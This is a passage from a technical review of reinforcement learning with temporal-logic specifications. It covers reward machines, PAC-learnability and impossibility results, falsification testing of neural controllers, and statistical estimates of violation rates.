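The equal division of shares undermines even the lower bound. Each new deadline takes half of the "committed" share, so the first deadline carries 1/2, the second 1/4 and the eleventh 1/2048. Suppose there is no blurring, and a run repeatedly leaves the region for one observation at a time, meeting its first ten deadlines and missing all later ones. The failed shares add up to 1/1024, so for small r the return is about 0.999. Yet the run violates the formula, and a policy that always produces such runs satisfies it with probability 0. A return close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a trained policy satisfies the formula, and one has to measure how often it does.

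Bozkurt and colleagues ran experiments in five simulated environments: a cart-pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, x was a horizontal position, scaled so that it started around 0. The partial task was to go above 3, then below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The full task also required x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of any visit to either target. All agents trained for 400,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for neural-network policies. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 episodes after every 5,000 steps.

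The comparison agents received the formula's robustness as their reward at each step. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, while others had a recurrent neural network, which learns what to store.

| Task | Satisfaction rate with the reward machine | Comparison agents |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | quickly reached 1 | lower, except on one robot arm (Fetch), where they were competitive |
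| Full | 1 or close to it | much lower than on the partial task |

Bozkurt and colleagues smoothed their curves of the rates by first taking the highest value in a moving window, so the curves slightly overstate the rates. They report that their agents did better on Fetch with the full task than with the partial one, which suggests that performance on the partial task was imperfect there. A version of the machine without blurring had almost the same satisfaction rates but usually smaller margins.

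These results show that the machine works well as a whole, but not whether its memory or its reward is responsible. The comparison agents differed in both, and no agent combined the machine's memory with the robustness reward, or the machine's reward with the comparison agents' memory. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 in every state, so they didn't test the two-discount scheme. This omission probably mattered little, because an agent that has finished these tasks can accept at every step, and a single discount mainly encourages it to finish sooner.

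The paper's definition of robustness uses the maximum for "and", but the standard operator is the minimum. This looks like a misprint, because the paper gives 1.5 as the highest possible score, and the minimum produces that score when x turns at 4.5, halfway between the target's edge at 3 and the safety limit at 6. The inequalities for the central band also have their signs reversed, so no position satisfies both as printed.

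Memory is the method's main practical limit. Every observation that starts a deadline can add an entry to the list, and because the times between observations are real numbers, two entries may never have the same clock value. In the experiments, the list held up to 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards new entries and treats their shares as failed, so an agent can lose reward without violating anything. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest removing entries whose outcome is already settled and storing ranges of clock values instead of single values.

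### Other ways to define the events

In April 2026, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues kept the machine small by having the designer draw it and using STL only to trigger transitions. For instance, a transition can occur when the lower end of a formula's robustness interval rises above a threshold. They argue that automatic translation tends to produce large automata in which the original task is hard to recognise.

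In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door in a grid world. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, the average reward was 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 with plain PPO, over five training runs each. A quick success earns nearly 1 and a failure earns 0, so probably only one of the five plain PPO agents learned the task. On the 7 by 7 grid there was no real difference.

A hand-drawn machine doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest return completes the task. In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart-pole task, the cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay near A and collect 2 per step. To prevent this, the researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the formula F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0) became true, meaning that the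 cart had stayed on A's side for 300 steps.

Quantitative reward monitors replace true and false with degrees of truth. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give each proposition a value between 0 and 1, and their monitors store running minima and maxima in registers. For "a, then b", the reward rises as the agent gets closer to satisfying each part, whereas a true-or-false monitor gives no reward until the agent has satisfied both. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the size of the formula.

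On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip up to a target height, average task completion was 94.8% with the quantitative monitor, 4.8% with a true-or-false monitor, and 99.1% with the environment's hand-written reward. The quantitative monitor's advantage depends on a useful measure of progress. In small grid worlds, where straight-line distance ignores obstacles, the two monitors performed similarly. The theory also has a gap, because the paper's product MDP includes the monitor's state but not its register values. Two runs that reach the same product state can therefore earn different rewards for the same step.

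In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) made the propositions more expressive. An ordinary LTL automaton needs a program that decides which propositions are true in each state, and someone usually has to write this program for each task. They allow propositions such as "the robot is within distance r of the shelf, the item's code is H123, and its weight is below 10", and use a general-purpose solver for logical and arithmetic constraints to decide whether each one is true. The rest of the translation is the same as for LTL on finite runs. To make this possible, they exclude comparisons between a variable's present value and its next one, which can make the logic undecidable.

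The rewards are as rare as those of any true-or-false automaton, so the method combines two ways of reusing experience. One is hindsight experience replay. In the other, the agent simulates the automaton to work out what reward each step would have earned from every other automaton state, so a single step in the environment provides a training example for each of those states. The methods were compared on four car-parking tasks, with 20 training runs per method, and on one of the hardest tasks only the combination learned to succeed.

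## What successful training guarantees

When training on a temporal-logic reward goes well, people may say that the agent has learned the specification. This can mean three different things:

- The reward is correct, meaning that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability.
- The algorithm is reliable, meaning that after a number of steps known in advance it will very probably have found a policy close to the best one.
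- The trained policy complies, meaning that this particular network satisfies the formula, either always or with a stated probability.

Showing that a reward is correct requires a proof that holds in every environment where the agent might train. Showing that an algorithm is reliable also requires a bound on the number of samples. Neither result shows that the trained network complies with the formula, which requires evidence about the network itself. For example, if the best possible policy satisfies the formula in only 60% of runs, a correct reward and a reliable algorithm will together produce a policy that violates it in about 40%.

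### Correct rewards for unknown environments

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal eventually (F goal) and can choose between two routes. The short route takes it straight to the goal half the time and into a dead end otherwise. The long route leads to the goal through a locked door that opens with probability 0.001 at each step. The long route is better because the door eventually opens with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the short route has a return of 0.5 and the long route only about 0.09, because the average wait is 1,000 steps. A discount factor of 0.9999 raises the long route's return to 0.91 and corrects the ranking. If the door instead opened with probability 0.00001 at each step, the long route's return would drop to 0.09 again.

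Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every discounted reward has this problem. For any rewards and discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return doesn't have the highest satisfaction probability. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run, so a larger reward machine doesn't help. The two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is correct only when its constant r is below a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

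Maximising the average reward per step removes the preference for early arrival. A reward machine can give 0 per step before the robot reaches the goal and 1 per step from then on. Over an endless run, the average is 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. For a "never" formula, the machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

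Alur and colleagues show that no machine that reads only the labels can be correct in every environment for the formula G F b, which means "b is true infinitely often". Such a machine has to give a higher average reward when b is always true than when b is never true. A run where b is true once every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward is close to that of a run where b is never true. A policy that makes b true at every step in 99% of runs and never in the rest can therefore get more reward than a policy that satisfies the formula in every run but rarely makes b true.

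Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, constructed one that can. Their machine stores the automaton's state and every transition seen so far. The known transitions determine regions where the agent could stay forever while satisfying the formula, and the machine assigns one action to each state in these regions. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent is in such a region and has kept to the assigned actions. An agent that departs from these actions receives no reward until it discovers a new transition, which may change the regions.

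The translation also preserves near-optimality, so a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Its main drawback is that the number of possible sets of seen transitions grows exponentially with the size of the environment. The reward does need some memory, however. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward based only on the current transition has the same long-run average whether the car visits once or never, because a single visit has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps.

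Every LTL formula has a correct reward, but that reward uses long-run averages, and no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal average after a fixed number of samples in an unknown environment. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but no single discounted reward is correct in every environment.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual standard for a reliable algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for classification. The user chooses an error ε (the "approximately") and a failure probability δ (the "probably"). After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible.

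The number N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Otherwise the user wouldn't know when to stop, because the algorithm is still learning those probabilities.

Such algorithms exist for ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed to reach error ε with S states, A actions and H steps grows as SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many.

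*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H states of any run decide whether the run satisfies it. For example, "a is true now and at the next step" is finitary. The paper's examples of non-finitary formulas, taken from standard control problems, are "the pole always stays up", "the car eventually reaches the goal" and "the pendulum eventually stays up for ever".

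### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses the formula F h and two environments, each with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to h with probability p and the second leads to q with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. In both, the agent can never leave h or q once it gets there.

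In each environment, a policy that always takes the right action satisfies the formula with probability 1, and one that always takes the wrong action satisfies it with probability 0. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the agent leaves g at the same rate whichever action it takes, and the action it takes when it leaves leads to h in exactly one of the environments. So no policy can be within, say, 0.1 of the best probability in both.

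Until the agent has left g at least once, its samples are the same in both environments, and it can only guess. The probability of leaving g at least once in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the agent never leaves, it picks the wrong policy in at least one of the environments with probability at least ½. A failure probability of δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

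| p | Chance that 100,000 tries reveal the difference | Tries needed for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | over 99.99% | 16,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63% | 161,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 1.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0% | 16 million |

Whatever N a user fixes in advance, the algorithm fails if p is small enough. But p does not affect the satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0, because the agent is certain to leave g eventually in an unending run.

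Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that determines whether the formula holds if it repeats forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, some continuation can still reverse the outcome. For "never q", the pattern is "not q" and the reversal is a visit to q. They assign the pattern to the waiting states, its endless repetition to one exit and the reversal to the other, so that, as before, satisfying the formula means leaving by the correct exit. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas.

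Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including the two-discount method, on the environments with three states. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples each algorithm needed to be within 0.1 of the best policy in 90% of attempts. The number rose steeply as p fell.

### Giving the formula a deadline

The simplest reply is to use only formulas whose truth depends on a fixed number of steps. An STL formula qualifies if all its time intervals are bounded. The following car's specification, for example, depends on seven samples. For such formulas, Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward that is correct in every environment. It is 1 after the last step if the run satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. PAC algorithms for fixed-length tasks then apply, provided there are finitely many states and actions and the state includes whatever memory the formula needs.

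Deadlines help because a transition too rare to appear in training is usually too rare to matter before the deadline. A transition with probability 10⁻⁶ per step occurs in about 0.1% of 1,000-step runs, so an agent that ignores it loses little.

The guarantee doesn't extend to robustness rewards, which can favour a different policy. A single reward at the end of an episode is hard to learn from. A formula with a deadline doesn't constrain what happens after the deadline, so a policy can be near-optimal for "no collision in the first 1,000 steps" and still collide at step 1,001.

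Interpreting an ordinary LTL formula over finite traces can change its meaning by more than adding a deadline. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) points out that "always eventually p" and "eventually always p" then both mean only that p is true at the last step.

### Making the distant future count for less

Objectives without a deadline can also limit the influence of late events. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that any objective that gives each infinite run a score is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. An algorithm can then treat the task as lasting only H steps.

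Discounted returns meet this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two runs that agree for 66 steps have returns within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens later. An LTL formula scores every run as 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal, and the condition holds only for finitary formulas. Not every objective needs to meet the condition, but designers can use it to check a new objective without analysing any environment.

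The two-discount reward also passes the test for any fixed r. The algorithm can then find a policy with nearly the highest return after a known number of samples, but nobody can tell whether r is small enough for that policy to do well at satisfying the formula. Reducing r makes the reward correct in more environments, but training then needs more samples because more steps affect the return.

Discounted LTL gives each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1. If p first becomes true at step n, "eventually p" scores λⁿ, and if p first becomes false at step n, "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ. Alur and colleagues (2023) prove that this logic is PAC-learnable. If all operators have the same factor, there is also a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's score. A designer then gets both a correct reward and a reliable algorithm.

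However, a high score no longer means that the agent is likely to satisfy the original formula. With λ = 0.99, a run that first violates "always p" at step 500 scores 0.993. In the environments with three states and p = 10⁻⁶, an agent that always takes the wrong action violates "never q" in every unending run, but scores about 0.9999 on average. The algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal score because the right and wrong actions score almost the same.

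Discounting also allows compromises between requirements that can't both hold. No run satisfies "always p, and eventually not p". Under discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, an agent that can make p false whenever it chooses gets its highest score, about 0.5, by waiting 69 steps before doing so. It has to count those steps, and with λ = 0.999 there are 693 of them. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

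### Knowing something about the environment

Another approach keeps LTL's usual meaning but requires information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the environment's ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy in a finite environment, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. The environment's recurrence time is the largest value over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

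Given this number T, the algorithm builds a model from counts of the observed transitions. It treats any action it has tried too few times as leading to certain success, computes the best policy in this optimistic model and follows it for T steps. This steers the agent towards those actions. The algorithm stops when the policy can no longer reach any of them within T steps. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

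T replaces the missing information about rare transitions. In the environments with three states, p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1 make T about 2.3 million. If the user doesn't know T but knows the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues give an upper bound:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

This bound can be far too large to use. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 600 billion steps, although the true T may be tiny.

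*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, but it measures performance during learning. A policy's shortfall is the difference between the best satisfaction probability and its own, and the regret after K episodes is the total shortfall of the K policies used. The algorithm keeps regret to the order of √K, so running 100 times as many episodes reduces the bound on the average shortfall about tenfold. A user can stop when this bound is small enough. The expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from those used is then within the bound, although some individual policies may be much worse.

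A guarantee in the limit is still possible without a known lower bound on p_min. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) run a PAC algorithm in stages. At stage k they assume that p_min is at least 1/2^k and set both the allowed error and the failure probability to 1/2^k. If the true p_min is 10⁻⁶, the assumption becomes correct at stage 20. Later the allowed error drops below the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error of optimal must be optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

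From some stage onwards, then, every policy the algorithm outputs is optimal. Le and colleagues obtain a similar result for average rewards by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. Under either result, a user can't tell when this stage has been reached, because it depends on the unknown probabilities. A policy that has stayed the same for ten stages may still change when the agent first sees a rare transition.

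### From the theorem to one trained network

All these results concern what an algorithm will probably produce, but an engineer has one policy and wants to know whether it complies. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, show that rare transitions cause problems here too, even though the policy no longer has to be learned. They fix a policy in a finite but unknown environment and seek a certificate that the policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate gives each state a non-negative rank that decreases on average at every step outside the target.

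The paper proves that no algorithm can check such a certificate from a number of samples that depends only on δ and the numbers of states and actions. In that many samples, a state that the agent leaves with probability 10⁻⁹ can look the same as a trap, but the certificate is valid in only one of the two cases. The paper says that learning a certificate is impossible for the same reason. The proof of this second claim has a gap, because an algorithm could guess a valid certificate. In the paper's three-state example, ranks of 2, 1 and 0 are valid however rare the last transition is. The conclusion still holds, because in other environments the unseen transitions determine which of two states must have the higher rank.

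Learning becomes possible again if p_min is known. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and uses the expected number of steps to the target as the rank. If the estimates are close enough, the certificate also holds in the real environment. For a formula with a deadline, one can instead run the fixed policy many times and statistically bound the probability that it satisfies the formula.

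Even with a correct reward and a formula that has a deadline, three gaps remain between the theorems and a trained network.

The guarantees assume a finite number of states, and most also assume that the algorithm can treat each one separately. A robot described by ten quantities, each rounded to 100 levels, has 10²⁰ states, so a bound proportional to the number of states is useless. A neural network treats similar states alike instead of learning about each one separately, but nothing ensures that it can represent the best policy, or even a good one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a worst-case result for learning the best policy in a given class. Without further assumptions, the number of samples needed can be on the order of the smallest of three quantities, divided by ε²: the number of action sequences, the number of policies in the class, and the number of states times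 the number of actions. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ action sequences.

Networks also have trouble with the discount factors that make LTL rewards correct. Kazemi and colleagues cite evidence that over long horizons the values of the best action and the other actions can become too close for a network to tell apart. In the two-discount scheme with r = 0.001, one wasted step before acceptance lowers the return by about a millionth. An agent that can't detect this difference may waste every step and never satisfy the formula.

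Training may also stop far from the best policy. Convergence theorems for Q-learning assume that values are stored in a table and that every action is tried in every state infinitely often, whereas engineers stop training a network when the budget runs out or the return stops rising. A level return doesn't show that the policy is nearly optimal, because the algorithm may have reached a poor policy that small changes don't improve. On the cart-pole task with rare automaton rewards, for example, soft actor-critic ended with a much worse policy than other algorithms found.

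Finally, the theorems apply to the environment that supplied the samples, which is usually a simulator. Small errors in the simulator have limited effects when the formula has a deadline. If the simulator's next-state probabilities are wrong by a total of 10⁻⁶ at each step, a policy's probability of satisfying a 1,000-step formula is wrong by at most 0.001. This limit disappears without a deadline. For example, if the simulator omits a one-in-a-million transition into a forbidden state, a policy can satisfy "never enter that state" in every simulated run and violate it with probability 1 in reality.

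## Testing a trained agent with simulated runs

Once training ends, engineers can freeze the policy's parameters and run the policy in a simulator as many times as time and computing power allow. A monitor scores each run against the formula. Engineers can discover that a violation is possible by picking starting states and disturbances that are likely to cause one. To estimate how often violations happen, they can instead draw the starting states and disturbances at random from the conditions expected in use.

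### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for one run that violates the specification. The tester chooses which quantities may vary, such as how hard the car in front brakes, and sets a range for each. An optimisation algorithm picks values from these ranges, the simulator runs the closed loop with them, and the monitor returns the robustness. The algorithm then looks for values that lower the robustness. The search ends when the robustness falls below zero, and engineers can replay the run that violated the specification.

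Suppose a trained policy drives the rear car. Both cars start at 10 metres per second, 11 metres apart. Each second, the policy sets the rear car's speed to the front car's speed one second earlier, plus half the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 metres, or minus half the shortfall. A real network's rule would be far more complicated, but the tester doesn't need to know the rule. The front car slows at t = 1 and t = 4, and the tester can choose each drop in speed, from 0 to 4 metres per second. As before, the specification requires that the gap is always at least 4 metres, and that a two-second stretch in which the gap stays between 8 and 15 metres begins by t = 4.

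| Run | Drop at t = 1 | Drop at t = 4 | Gaps from t = 0 to t = 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 11, 11, 9, 10, 10.5, 9.75, 10.4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11, 11, 9, 10, 10.5, 8.75, 9.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 11, 11, 9, 10, 10.5, 7.75, 9.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 11, 11, 7, 9, 10, 8.5, 9.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 11, 11, 7, 9, 10, 7.5, 9.25 | −0.5 |

Increasing the drop at t = 4 lowers the score in run 2 but lowers it no further in run 3, because the stretch from t = 0 to t = 2 still scores 1. The algorithm therefore goes back to run 2 and increases the drop at t = 1. In run 5, the settling clause fails because every permitted stretch contains a gap of 7 or 7.5 metres, although the gap never comes near 4 metres. Both brakings are needed to cause this violation.

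About 9% of the possible pairs of drops lead to a violation, so random guessing would find one after about 11 runs on average. A guided search is worthwhile when violations are much rarer. The outcome also depends on the ranges the tester allows for the drops. If the tester limits each drop to 3 metres per second, this policy has no violations. If the ranges include braking that no real car can manage, a counterexample may not matter.

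### Tests on learned controllers

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) presented an early benchmark for learned controllers in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*. They collected nine simulated industrial systems, including adaptive cruise control, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing, each with a conventional controller. They then trained replacements by reinforcement learning and tried to falsify both kinds of controller using two tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search algorithms each. They repeated every search 30 times, with up to 300 simulations per search.

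The table gives the number of successful searches out of 30 for two of the systems. The cruise controller had to keep a safe distance from the car in front for 50 seconds while the search set that car's acceleration. The fuel controller had to keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of its target. The abbreviations in the first column stand for training algorithms.

| Controller | Breach, Nelder–Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, simulated annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
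|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No search algorithm was best in every case. SOAR never falsified the TD3 cruise controller, which Nelder–Mead falsified in 25 searches. But SOAR did best on the conventional fuel controller, where neither Breach algorithm found a violation.

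Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. The methods' success rates can't fully support this, because a search also fails when the controller has no violation to find. On a steam condenser, for instance, every search falsified the conventional controller with its first simulation, but no search falsified any of the learned controllers, which may have been safe.

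### Cheaper simulations and better guesses

A search may need hundreds of simulations, and a large network makes each one slower. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) replace the network during the search with a small program made of one or a few linear controllers. Their tool, Synthify, adjusts this proxy until it behaves much like the network, then searches for violations with the proxy in control. An input that causes a violation under the proxy may not cause one under the network, so the network still has to be run on the inputs the search finds.

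Synthify also handles specifications that join many requirements with "and". An ordinary search tends to keep finding violations of the requirement that is easiest to violate. Synthify instead picks one requirement at a time. It usually picks at random, and otherwise picks the one that looks most promising.

Synthify found a violation in all 50 attempts on each of eight systems with neural controllers. The established tool PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5% of attempts on average and found nothing on three systems. The violations Synthify found covered 83.9% of the individual requirements, against 35.3% for PSY-TaLiRo. When Shi and colleagues removed the proxy, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7% and the average time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds. Removing the selection of requirements left the success rate at 100% but cut coverage to 46%. They had excluded seven other systems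 because those systems' controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments, so the perfect success rate applies to controllers already known to fail.

An annual competition compares falsification tools on shared problems, allowing ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from July 2026. One problem is a neural controller that moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. Whenever the position error exceeds a tolerance, it must fall back within that tolerance in 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. Uniformly random inputs violated this requirement in all ten attempts, after an average of 39 simulations, while the guided tool ForeSee needed an average of 73. With a slightly looser tolerance, which made violations rarer, random inputs produced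 no violation in any attempt, but ForeSee found one in nine of its ten attempts.

Researchers have recently begun using language models to search for inputs that violate a requirement. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give a model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten earlier simulations, including the robustness and the moment in the run that determined it. The model then proposes the next input. One requirement limits a car's speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards narrowly meets the requirement, with a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness of 0.42. Full throttle throughout violates it, with a robustness of −0.21.

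A language model can infer from the word "throttle" that the throttle raises speed, which a numerical optimiser has to discover by trial. On this requirement, a small model needed 25.2 simulations on average when it saw only numbered inputs and scores, and 1.4 when it also saw the names and the formula. With a larger model, the method matched or beat the best 2025 competition tool on 14 of 21 requirements.

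It did poorly on most of the neural controllers. With a budget of 100 simulations, it found a violation of the magnet requirement in one attempt out of ten, and it found none with the looser tolerance or on a steam condenser with a neural controller. It found a violation of another magnet requirement with its first simulation every time, but so did the small model without names or formula, so understanding the system probably contributed little to this success. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method works best when signal names reveal cause and effect.

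### Reinforcement learning as the attacker

The methods above choose the whole input before a simulation starts. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) train a second agent, the attacker, to choose the input step by step. In the car example, the attacker would control the front car and could decide when to brake after seeing how the follower reacted.

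Their method handles formulas of the form "always φ". After each step the attacker receives the reward

e^(−ρ) − 1

where ρ is the current score of φ. A score of 2 earns about −0.86, a score of 0 earns 0, and a score of −2 earns about 6.4. One serious violation therefore outweighs several comfortable steps, and the sum of rewards roughly tracks the worst moment of the run. Aksaray and colleagues used the same exponential with the opposite sign to train agents to satisfy an "always" formula.

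Akazaki and colleagues used two learning algorithms, DDQN and A3C, to search for inputs that make a simulated car with automatic transmission violate its requirements. They ran 20 searches per requirement, with up to 200 simulations per search. For a speed limit, DDQN found a violation in every search and A3C in 65%, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method never found one. On two requirements about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of searches and DDQN in only 5% and 10%. Gears take whole-number values, so small changes to the input often leave the score unchanged, and DDQN also tended to choose extreme inputs, which don't violate these requirements. All these rates are somewhat inflated because the paper reports each algorithm with the time step that worked best for it.

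CRLFal, a newer attacker, took part in the 2026 competition. Its reward measures how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation, which gives the attacker more to learn from than robustness does. Khandait and colleagues report that CRLFal found violations of two gear requirements in all ten attempts, after 41 and 23 simulations on average. The language-model method of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found no violation of either, but it followed different rules for the shape of the inputs.

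### When the search finds nothing

Akazaki and colleagues say that a failed search for a violation suggests to some extent that a system is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on the search, and it can be weak. For the TD3 cruise controller, a tester who used only SOAR would have run 30 searches, with up to 9,000 simulations in total, without finding a violation that another algorithm usually found within 300 simulations.

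A search can miss violations for several reasons. The score may be flat over large parts of the input range, as with gears, so the algorithm cannot tell which direction to search. In a formula that mixes units, one margin can hide changes in another. ForeSee avoids this by computing robustness for one selected part of the formula at a time and treating the other parts as true or false. The violating inputs may also occupy a region so small that no simulation lands in it.

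Even a million simulations leave gaps between the tested inputs. Ruling out a violation in those gaps requires knowing how much the behaviour can change from one input to the next, which is the starting point for proofs over all runs. Part-X, a tool that falls between testing and proof, divides the input range into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness in each, and estimates how likely each region is to contain violations. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the fitted models match the true robustness between the tested inputs.

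A successful search proves that the simulated system can violate the formula, but the number of violations found does not indicate how often they happen in use, because the algorithm was looking for unusual conditions.

### Estimating the violation rate

The tester estimates how often the agent violates its specification by drawing starting states and disturbances at random, with the frequencies expected in use, and counting violations over independent runs. This method is called statistical model checking. The tester doesn't have to inspect the agent's network or the simulator's equations, and the estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of variables that describe the system.

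Suppose 1,000 runs produce no violation. If the true violation rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.3%. After N clean runs, the limit is about 3/N, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If 5 of the 1,000 runs violate the formula, the exact Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 1.05%.

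A tester who wants an estimate of any satisfaction probability, high or low, can use Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that the observed share of satisfying runs differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2Nε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence, this expression has to be at most 0.05 with ε = 0.01, which takes N = 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many. The inequality requires so many runs because it allows for the hardest case, a rate near 50%. If violations are rare and the tester only needs to show that the rate is below 1%, 299 runs without a violation are enough.

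These calculations assume that the tester fixed the policy and the number of runs beforehand. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 0.3%, and tests each on 1,000 runs. Each policy has about a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 64%. If the team ships a policy chosen this way, its clean record no longer supports the 0.3% limit, and the team needs to test it again on new runs.

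The estimate also applies only to runs of the tested length. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each step.

| Steps | Time at ten steps per second | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 63% |
| unending | unending | 100% |

A test of 1,000 runs with 1,000 steps each has a 37% chance of showing no failure. If it shows none, the resulting upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% per run. At that rate, a car that drove 1,000 such runs would have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

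### A lower limit for the next score

A count of violations doesn't show how narrowly each run met or missed the specification. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses the runs' robustness scores to calculate a lower limit for the next run's score, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose the tester simulates 99 independent runs, called calibration runs, and sorts their scores. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of scoring no lower than the fifth-lowest calibration score. If that score is 0.6 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres. For K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the limit is the score that leaves ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ of the K scores at or above it. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, and with 19 the limit is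 the lowest score.

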